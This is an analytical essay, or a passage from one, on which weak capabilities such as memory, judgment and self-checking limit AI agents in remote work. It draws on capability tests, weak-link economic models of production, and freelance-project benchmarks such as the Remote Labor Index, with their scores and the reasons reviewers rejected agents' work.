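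For several abilities, they cite a trend. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. They have less evidence for intuitive physics, where the best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. There they rely on the hope that general progress will carry over. They call storage the most uncertain gap, though they are encouraged by the attention AI companies are giving it.

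Khoja, speaking for himself, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This is largely a forecast about memory, because a model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% and still need more than half of the points for long-term memory storage to pass 95%.

The forecast also depends on the rule about tools. If testers let that model keep notes, and it gained the six points that mostly involve text, it would reach 96 without a breakthrough in memory. Khoja and Hiscott would presumably call this a contortion, since they argue that a real solution may have to change the model's parameters, but a firm might accept the notes.

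Newer models could already do better than GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the test shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would improve on GPT-5's result if it ran inside an agent scaffold, especially for memory. He didn't run the test, and he doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on every ability.

### What a zero for memory says about jobs

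Even a fresh set of scores wouldn't be enough to show that a weak ability limits remote work. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure mental abilities rather than economically valuable know-how, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They weighted the abilities equally because they didn't want to assume which ones matter most in AI systems. Hearing therefore counts as much as memory, although Ruth could do most of her job without playing any audio.

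GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, including ten on long-term memory storage, seven on speed, and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision. The size of the storage loss doesn't show that memory is the biggest obstacle to replacing remote workers, because the same reasoning would make speed the second biggest, which is implausible.

The zero also depends on how the test divides abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Averaging GPT-5's zero for storage and four for retrieval would give it 2 out of 10 for long-term memory. With nine equally weighted abilities, its total would rise only slightly, to 61%, and it would have no zeros, but it would still forget the phone number.

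A deeper problem with borrowing tests from psychology is that the evidence supporting them comes from people. Someone who can repeat a word list after two days probably has a memory that also helps at work, and psychologists have a century of data on how such abilities correlate in people. They don't have such data for language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) leaves open whether the adapted tasks measure the same property in a machine, and whether results under different memory, tool and prompting conditions are comparable. The theory's long record with people can't settle either question.

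Hendrycks and colleagues, like Khoja and Hiscott, treat long-term storage and continual learning as much the same thing, but their tasks mostly test storage. Leaving out the pie charts would earn a point for following preferences, but none of the nine tasks requires applying a lesson elsewhere, as Ruth did in her memo.

The closest test of that kind of learning is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is worth one point under reasoning. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 did not earn the point. Since the test fits in one session, GPT-5's failure can't be due to a lack of long-term storage. It may be closer to Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly than to Patel's complaint that they forget.

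Other capabilities that experts name have no score of their own. Communication is spread across several abilities. In one task, the model must judge whether a shopper is likely to know that the sealed can of crisps she picked up is mouldy inside, and the reading tasks include noticing when a text doesn't contain the answer. GPT-5 got full marks for understanding other people's beliefs, for reading and for writing. It also got the one point for planning, which involves problems like the three-city trip. None of these tasks requires an agent to ask a manager what "renewal" means, or to work on a project for several days and recover from any errors it makes.

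AI agents also lack judgment. *a bad definition of agi* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to restructure some code. It followed the instructions exactly and made the code more confusing, but it didn't say the change was a bad idea until it was asked. Sonnet hadn't forgotten anything, and a better memory wouldn't have made it raise the problem sooner.

Hendrycks and colleagues still think memory storage is perhaps the most important bottleneck. They argue that "amnesia" would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storage. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, so improving the strong parts achieves little. This comparison fits GPT-4 and GPT-5 only loosely, because both scored zero on storage, yet GPT-5 can do a great deal of work that GPT-4 couldn't. How well it fits a particular job may depend on how much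 the job needs the weak ability and whether anyone can supply it from outside.

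## When one weak ability caps the whole job

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model, like an engine, is only as good as its worst part. If so, a zero for memory should lower a model's total score by far more than a tenth. But their scoring adds up the ten abilities, so good hearing can make up for having no memory at all. How much one weakness lowers overall performance depends on how the abilities combine, and both AI researchers and economists have formulas for that.

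### From the average to the minimum

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescores the same test with a power mean, a kind of average that can be made more or less forgiving of weaknesses:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities, *s_i* is the score on ability *i* as a fraction of human level, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. A model with 90% on one ability and 10% on another would get 50% as an average, 30% as a geometric mean, 18% as a harmonic mean and 10% as a minimum.

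Fourati's combined measure is the average of M_p over every *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% as a plain average but only 24% on the combined measure, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%. (The published average for GPT-5 is 57%, so his figures differ slightly from those below.)

A geometric mean has trouble with zeros, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a floor of 0.000001. He also imagines a future model that matches GPT-5 in everything except memory storage, where it scores 30%. Applying his formulas to GPT-5's ten published scores gives these results:

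| Way of combining the scores | Memory 0%, floor 0.000001 | Memory 0%, floor 0.01 | Memory 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Combined measure | 23% | 36% | 54% |

Raising GPT-5's memory score by 30 points would raise the average by three points and the geometric mean by 39. The same increase in speed would also raise the average by three points, but it would raise the geometric mean only from 15% to 16%. By this measure, memory is by far GPT-5's worst problem.

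The size of the memory bottleneck is partly an assumption, though, because it depends on the floor, the number used in place of zero. The first two columns describe the same model with the same test results and differ only in their floor. With a floor of 0.01, better memory adds 15 points to the geometric mean instead of 39. With a floor a thousand times smaller than Fourati's, GPT-5's score would halve again, to about 8%. Fourati chose his floor to keep the calculation stable and calls it too small to affect the scores. That is true of the nine other abilities but not of the total. Choosing a floor on better grounds would require knowing how much an agent can do with no memory, which is what the formula was supposed to reveal.

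Fourati also chose to leave out values of *p* below −1, because at those values the score would hardly move until the weakest ability improved, making it a poor gauge of progress. That may be sensible for a gauge, but it has no bearing on how abilities combine at work. He notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The puzzles don't require remembering anything from an earlier session, so the similar scores can't confirm that his measure gives memory the right weight.

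Strict averages also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60% to about 1%, because the model transcribes speech perfectly but scores zero on rhythm and musical judgment. Those zeros wouldn't affect a firm that only wants its meetings transcribed.

### Output as a product

Economists have studied weak links in production for much longer. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components, exploded because one type of seal, the O-ring, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the disaster to introduce a model of firms in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. Leaving out machinery and buildings, expected output is

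y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where *n* is the number of tasks, *B* is output per worker when every task goes perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for the lack of a good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

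Suppose an agent makes Ruth's deck on renewals in five tasks. It scores 0.95 on four of them, but only 0.4 on interpreting the manager's vague request. Multiplying the five scores gives a deck worth about 33% of a perfect one. Perfecting the four good tasks would raise that to 40%, while bringing the interpretation up to 0.95 would raise it to 77%. If the other four tasks were at 0.5, however, the same improvement in interpretation would raise the deck's value only from 2.5% to 6%. Improving a weak ability adds more value when the other abilities are strong, so a gap that hardly mattered in GPT-4 may matter a lot in a later model.

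Kremer's *q* describes how well a task is done in a particular job, which is different from an ability score. If GPT-5's memory score of zero were multiplied in as a *q*, the result would be zero for every job, but GPT-5 plainly isn't worthless in every job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weak links to the whole American economy. Apart from some weights, they combine tasks like this:

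Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. This is Fourati's formula without the 1/n, and with p = (σ−1)/σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes *p* about −2.3, stricter than anything in Fourati's range. At that setting, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of every other task.

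They have some evidence for a low σ. A survey of earlier estimates put the ease of replacing labour with capital at 0.3 on average, and newer studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

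One number for a whole economy can't identify the weak link in Ruth's job, but their history does suggest where the gains from automation come from. They calculate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If agents follow the same pattern, an agent that can do one more part of a job will add more than one that does its existing parts faster. The estimate is rough because the paper is a preliminary draft and its record of which tasks were automated, and when, comes from asking ChatGPT.

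### The value of the person who does the rest

When machines do most of a job well, the person who does the rest can become more valuable. The MIT economist David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the remaining human steps. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

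Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a reason based on the worker's time. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, and the qualities of the tasks multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, she can spend the freed time doing the others better, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose Ruth spends 30 hours a week on data and charts, at a quality of 0.9, and 10 hours working out what clients really want to know, at 0.5. Her decks are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of a perfect one. An agent then takes over the data and charts at the same quality. Ruth now has 40 hours for the clients' questions and raises that part to 0.8, so the decks are worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But if the agent's charts were only at 0.5, the decks would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, less than before, and the firm would do better not to use the agent for them.

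Whether to automate one task depends on whether the others are automated too. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several tasks at once or none at all, even when machines improve gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of their work. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

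Firms won't necessarily employ more workers when each one becomes more valuable. If Ruth can now serve four times as many clients, her firm might keep her and dismiss three other analysts, unless cheaper and better decks bring in enough new business. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes a similar point about demand, using the example of bank tellers, whose work changed after cash machines spread while demand for banking grew.

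Automation can also have the opposite effect on the remaining tasks. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, studies firms that don't know which tasks their workers prefer. When that ignorance is slight, automating one task lowers the cost of the others and reduces the value that workers add. When it is severe, automation can raise both the cost of the other tasks and the value that workers add. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how human and AI labour complement each other, although the real pattern probably varies and changes over time.

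### Working around a weak link

These formulas can overstate the effect of a weakness because they use a fixed list of tasks. People in a firm can reassign tasks, write things down, or use software for the part that a model does badly.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model one kind of workaround for a job whose steps have a fixed order. A person must check an agent's work before the job continues, but if the agent does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it doesn't need more checks. A firm may therefore give an agent a step that a person does better.

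In a hypothetical version of Ruth's job, she exports the figures, decides which customers count as renewals, and drafts the slides. The agent succeeds 95% of the time at exporting and 95% of the time at drafting, and each of those steps would take Ruth two hours. It classifies the renewals correctly only 80% of the time, but Ruth can do that step in 20 minutes. Each check takes her 30 minutes, and after a failure the agent starts again from the first step, at negligible cost.

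On its own, the middle step clearly belongs to Ruth, since checking the agent until it succeeds would take 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 minutes on average. But if she does it, she must also check the export before it and the slides after it:

30 ÷ 0.95 + 20 + 30 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 83 minutes

If the agent does all three steps, she checks only the slides:

30 ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 42 minutes

So the firm gives the agent the whole chain, including the weak step. It would make sense for Ruth to take the middle step back only if the agent succeeded at it less than about 40% of the time. Improving the agent's success rate there from 10% to 35% would therefore leave the step with Ruth, but a few more points would lead the firm to give it to the agent. Demirer and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that better AI may have little effect for a while and then suddenly make a different arrangement cheapest.

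They also looked for chains in data on real work. They combined ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's data on which tasks its models perform. They took the order of the tasks partly from practitioners' descriptions and partly from a language model. The steps that AI performs are next to each other more often than expected by chance. AI is also more likely to perform the same type of step in workflows where it performs the neighbouring steps. This fits the theory, but it could also happen because some stretches of work have better digital records than others.

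The example assumes that Ruth's check catches every failure. She would spot a broken chart, but the slides might look fine even if the agent had counted the wrong customers as renewals. Chaining works best for weaknesses that are visible in the finished product, and poor judgment often isn't.

If a person has to step in, it may be best to do so near the end of the job. In one version of his model, Kremer lets workers detect mistakes between stages, and he gives Rembrandt's workshop as an example. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Skill matters most in the late stages because a mistake there spoils more valuable work. A firm could use agents the same way, with a person finishing or rejecting what they produce.

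Given more time, a firm can also change how it divides work into jobs. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a broader job costs more in wages because the worker needs more skills, while splitting the work adds handover costs. AI lowers both costs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. A consultancy might have one person interpret every client's request and give agents clear briefs. The agents would be no better at understanding vague requests, but far fewer of their projects would require them to.

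Developers can also work directly on the weak ability. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has new ideas raising productivity in every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also questions their assumption that people and machines simply replace each other within a task. If the two work on a bottleneck together, better machines can make the person faster at it. Coey hasn't built a model with these changes, so he can't say how much they would speed things up.

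### When there is one binding constraint

Calling one weak ability *the* binding constraint is useful only when fixing it would help much more than fixing any other. Helping slightly more isn't enough, because some fix will always help most unless there is an exact tie. A fix helps that much when the job requires the ability, nobody else can easily supply it, and the agent is good enough at everything else to finish the work once it has it.

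Naming one weakness as the bottleneck can be misleading when an agent has two severe ones. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 at interpreting briefs and 0.4 at remembering clients' preferences, and does everything else perfectly. Its work is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of a person's. Repairing either weakness raises that to 0.4, a gain of 0.24, and then repairing the other raises it to 1, a gain of 0.6. Whichever is repaired second looks like the bottleneck, though both are equally severe. If the client rejects anything worth less than half of a person's work, the first repair wins the agent no projects, because its work is still worth only 0.4.

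In some jobs, one weak ability hardly limits the result. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Cheap agents could take over foolproof work despite many weaknesses. They might even make some other work foolproof, since an agent can produce twenty drafts of an advertisement for little money, though someone still has to recognise the good one.

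In other jobs, legal responsibility may do more than any missing ability to keep a human in the role. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. A 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automated, yet the United States now has 1.6 million of them. Official projections show their number growing by 5% through 2034 while the number of clerks falls by 6%. An accountant signs the audit and carries the legal risk, which an agent couldn't do even with better memory.

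Sometimes nobody can name the weak ability that keeps AI from doing a whole job. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), knew of no task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was still growing. He thinks people see other people's jobs as bundles of separate tasks because they don't know what those jobs involve.

A single missing capability is the main limit on agents across remote work only if it blocks them from a large share of the paid work. Jobs differ in how much they depend on each capability. For example, an assistant who has handled one executive's travel for five years relies on long-term memory far more than a freelancer who designs one logo for each client.

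## What goes wrong when agents attempt real freelance projects

A freelance client pays for finished files and either accepts or rejects them, so freelance projects test fairly directly whether an agent can substitute for a person. The main such test is the Remote Labor Index, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in October 2025. Each of its 240 projects includes a professional's completed work. The best agent at launch matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects, and by July 2026 the best result was about 16%. The reviewers also recorded why they rejected the rest, which makes it possible to estimate how much work is rejected for each kind of fault.

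### What the agents have to do

To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average. They collected 550 samples, threw many out, added some projects from elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

Each project has a written brief, the client's input files, and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. One client wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, plus 3D models, all made from a few photos. Another supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted three bathroom designs and six ways to furnish the apartment. A third wanted a browser game in which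 players merge falling objects.

Three reviewers compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They agree 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects where reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but dropped it because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Reviewers also allow the agent to leave out something minor if the professional did.

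Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the reviewers had accepted. They also rechecked 50 random projects and found no work that the reviewers had wrongly rejected, but a sample that small still allows an error rate of up to 5.8%. In that worst case, the best agent's true rate at launch would have been about 8%. The scores are reliable as rough estimates, but small gaps between agents mean little, since the difference between 2.5% and 2.1% is one project.

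### How the best score rose

The first leader was Manus, a commercial agent that completed six projects. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 3.75%, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% in a scaffold called Claude Cowork. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models then beat every earlier score: GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, Opus 4.8 with 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 with 15.8%.

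The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Fable 5 scored 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranks Fable 5 first at 15.8% and lists no score for later models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A newer model doesn't always do better, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%.

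The test setup changed along with the models. In the first tests, agents typically had an hour per project and could spend at most $30 on computing, though they spent $2.34 on average. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' computers had little of the right software installed and ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

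Neither organisation has published a score for an older model rerun under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from better models. By Brand and Burnham's account, Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software, yet it scored below 4%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same tools, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Fable 5's larger budget might have helped, although the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that few projects would hit the limit. Better models therefore probably explain much of the rise, but the increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could be due as much to the scaffold as to the model.

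### Why reviewers rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written reasons, from roughly 400 evaluations of the first agents, into four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | An empty file | 17.6% |
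| Inconsistencies | A house that changes from one view to the next | 14.8% |

The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable can have more than one fault, so they don't directly measure how many projects would succeed if a given fault were fixed.

The table sets limits on how many projects each fix could rescue. Suppose that agents fail 98% of projects, that every failure has at least one of the four faults, and that a project passes once its listed faults are gone. The three faults other than poor quality affect at most 35.7 + 17.6 + 14.8 = 68.1% of projects, so at least 98 − 68.1 = 29.9% failed on quality alone. Fixing quality would rescue all of those, and at most the 45.6% of projects that had a quality problem. The same reasoning gives limits for the other faults.

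| Fault cured, with the others left alone | Fewest projects rescued | Most projects rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 30% | 46% |
| Incomplete work | 20% | 36% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 2% | 18% |
| Inconsistencies | 0% | 15% |

On these assumptions, fixing poor quality would certainly rescue more projects than fixing corrupted files or inconsistencies, but it might not rescue more than fixing incomplete work. If all the overlap were between poor quality and the two rarer faults, finishing every job would rescue 36% of projects and better quality only 30%. Fixing both poor quality and incomplete work would rescue between 66% and 80%.

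The assumption that every failure has a listed fault may be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues say they gave each deliverable one or more categories, but also that rejections "predominantly" fall into these four. If another 10% of projects failed only for an unlisted reason, the minimum for quality would drop from 30% to 20%, and the minimum for incomplete work from 20% to 10%. It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all submissions or, as Scale AI describes them, of failed submissions. Because nearly every submission failed, the difference moves the limits by less than two percentage points.

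A bigger problem is that reviewers probably didn't record every fault. Their instructions were to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. A reviewer who opens an empty file can mark it as corrupted but can't judge the drawing it should have contained. If every failure had a label, the labels in the table would overlap so little that at least 82% of all projects must have had exactly one fault. Yet Scale AI reports that failed projects often had several. In one, the client wanted a different diamond cut in an existing ring. The agent ignored the client's picture and made two new images, which looked amateurish and didn't match each other.

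The real gains could therefore be smaller than the minimums in the table. This matters most for corrupted files, because a repaired file may still contain a bad drawing.

The table also describes the agents of 2025, and neither organisation has published a new count for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety shows only three Fable 5 deliverables, but none would pass as finished work, which suggests that poor quality is still common. Fable 5's ring, for example, looks much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded.

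### From a fault to a missing capability

Even a perfect count of faults wouldn't show which capability the agents lacked, because different shortcomings can cause the same fault. The 8-second video may have resulted from limited tools. Some of the agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, which produces clips only seconds long, so an 8-minute video would have taken dozens of clips and a lot of editing. Or the agent may have planned to make all the clips and lost track after the first, which would be a failure of long-horizon reliability. It may also have believed the video was finished and never checked its length, which would be a failure of self-checking.

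The house that changes from one view to the next is just as ambiguous. An architect would build one 3D model and take pictures of it from several sides. An image generator draws each view separately, so the windows can move. The agent might have used the generator because it couldn't operate the 3D software, or because it didn't realise that a client would care. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was a malformed shape with no surface detail.

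The 45.6% for poor quality may reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of taste, since a person with excellent taste who can't draw will also produce childlike drawings. Fable 5's ring is better evidence of weak taste, because the model could evidently use the software well enough to make a detailed ring, though the prongs may have been hard to shape.

An agent's activity log would show whether the agent ever opened the finished video, but logs can also be hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns about collections of failed runs in which someone has labelled the step that caused the failure. These collections test whether a system can diagnose a known failure, but they don't show how often that kind of failure happens or whether a failure has a single root cause. For one collection, MAST, three people checked how well they agreed on only 15 runs, and a language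 model labelled all 1,642.

Mazeika and colleagues think many of the failures happen because agents can't check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking means looking at something complex or interacting with it, as in architecture, games and websites. This would explain a lot of the table, since anyone who opened the empty file, watched the short video or compared the views of the house would notice the problem immediately. It also fits many of the successes, such as writing reports and coding simple interactive charts, where a model can check its work mostly by reading text.

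They don't say how many failures involved a missed check, but their test suggests that telling agents to check their work isn't enough. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files, inspect them, and look for errors in its code. It scored 2.1%, slightly below Manus, which had no such instruction. The comparison is weak because the models and scaffolds were different. Still, an agent that can't tell when a floor plan doesn't match the sketch won't catch the mistake by looking again. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace human reviewers was also far too generous, which the Center attributes to agents' weakness at using professional software. An agent might also see that its drawing is childlike but be unable to draw a better one.

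Scale AI explains the same failures differently, saying that agents are good at creating things from scratch but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. The diamond ring fits this explanation well, but some of the successes don't. Agents also succeeded at editing tasks such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment and merging voice-overs with intro and outro music. Standard audio software can do much of that work automatically, so how well the tools suit the job may matter more than whether the agent starts from scratch.

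### Other tests find other faults

Agents do much better on simpler jobs. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three agents 322 small, clearly defined jobs from Upwork, where the researchers work. Freelancers graded each result against a list of 5 to 20 requirements. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 met every important requirement in 40% of the jobs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each did so in about 20%.

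They then used software to group all the requirements by topic and compared the ones agents failed with the full set. Requirements about the format and content of the deliverable made up the largest share of failures, at 15.5%. Agents failed these less often than average, but they led to the most failures because they were so common, at 18.5% of all requirements. Requirements about financial reports made up only 3.4% of the total but 7.5% of failures, so agents failed them at more than twice the average rate.

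These groups show what each failed requirement was about, but give little evidence of why the agent failed it. Some of the failures probably came from the scaffold, which gave the agents no web access and let them read only text attachments, although JPG images were among the most common files that clients supplied. Claude completed 68% of the web and software jobs but only 21% of the administrative ones, which were mostly data entry and transcription. People don't usually find data entry harder than programming, but it is difficult for an agent that can't open the image containing the data.

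The grading method also affects which faults appear. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their lists favour objective requirements that a grader can verify quickly, and don't fully capture taste or polish. Wrong spreadsheet columns are easy to put on such a list. In the Remote Labor Index, where reviewers judge the deliverable as a whole, poor quality is the most common fault.

One test of office work, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), does separate tasks an agent does unreliably from tasks it can't do at all. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on invented client projects, producing emails, spreadsheets and slides. Each project had 166 files on average. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do using only those files. A typical task would take a professional an hour or two, and the agent must meet every requirement to pass.

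Each agent attempted every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed on 23% of its attempts, solving 11% of the tasks all eight times and 40% at least once. Solving that 40% every time would have raised its score from 23% to 40%, a large gain, but it never solved the other 60%, so it must have lacked something besides reliability there. The 60% may overstate how often agents would fail at ordinary office work, because the experts tried their tasks on leading models while writing them and adjusted them to be hard. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold hindered the agents. It included 79 tools, many of which merely repackaged standard Python tools that models can already use.

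Agents also scored lower in *APEX-Agents* when they had to create or edit a file than when they only had to write a reply. This is consistent with the file problems in the Remote Labor Index, although spreadsheet and slide tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Newer models have improved since these runs. Mercor, the company that runs the test, reports in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* that Claude Opus 5 passed on 43.5% of first attempts. Repeating the analysis with newer models may therefore give a different split between tasks that agents complete unreliably and tasks they can't complete at all.

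*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, collected from more than 250 experts and mostly based on projects they had already done. Many tasks require an agent to switch between typing commands and clicking through ordinary desktop programs. GPT-5.5 passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest, though it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test that uses only typed commands.

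Sun and colleagues list five parts an agent needs: a brain (reasoning and planning), eyes (reading the screen), a body (the working loop), hands (tools) and feet (the computer everything runs on). Only some of these parts belong to the model. Many programming agents can't read the screen because their scaffold doesn't give them access to it. Agents built to click through programs often can't write code or manage files. If either kind fails at a project that needs both sets of abilities, a better scaffold might fix the problem without a better model.

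The best agent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of the exam's 122 public tasks, with an average score of 77.4%. If each pass earned full marks, its failed attempts averaged about 58%. Much of the failed work is therefore partly right, but a client who wants a finished product may not be able to use it unless someone completes the rest.

The exam provides little evidence about agents' taste. Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because software can't objectively check the result. They accept reproducing an existing game, because software can compare the copy with the original. The falling-objects game in the Remote Labor Index is closer to the kind of task they reject, because its brief lets the designer decide how the game looks.

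### What self-contained projects leave out

The Remote Labor Index does not test whether agents can work in a team or find out what a client wants. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. When a brief was unclear or a file was missing, they resolved the problem with the freelancer before any agent saw the project. They also told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." So none of the agents' failures on the index can come from an inability to find out what the client wants.

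The test can't show a need for continual learning either. Each agent does each project once, with no earlier work for the same client and no comments to learn from. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork before Mazeika and colleagues recruited them. Some of the quality gap may come from what they learned in those hours, but the test can't separate experience from other sources of skill. *Continual Learning Exam* is better suited to this question because its assignments are linked. It also describes a test called ClawMark, where work lasts several simulated days and the online services change between turns.

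Other exclusions affect the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes agents look worse than they would on a random sample of freelance jobs. Leaving out client contact and teamwork probably makes them look better. Because reviewers had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser, the test contains a lot of video, 3D design and audio. Models are generally weaker at these than at text, so poor perception probably causes more failures here than it would in Ruth's job, where most of the work is figures and slides.

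Scores vary greatly with the type of work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found top scores of 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents, and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index projects take people far longer than the other benchmarks' tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents fail short projects about as often as long ones, so length alone can't explain the low scores. The projects aren't necessarily worth more, either. Brand and Burnham note that the average project cost the client about $600, and that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

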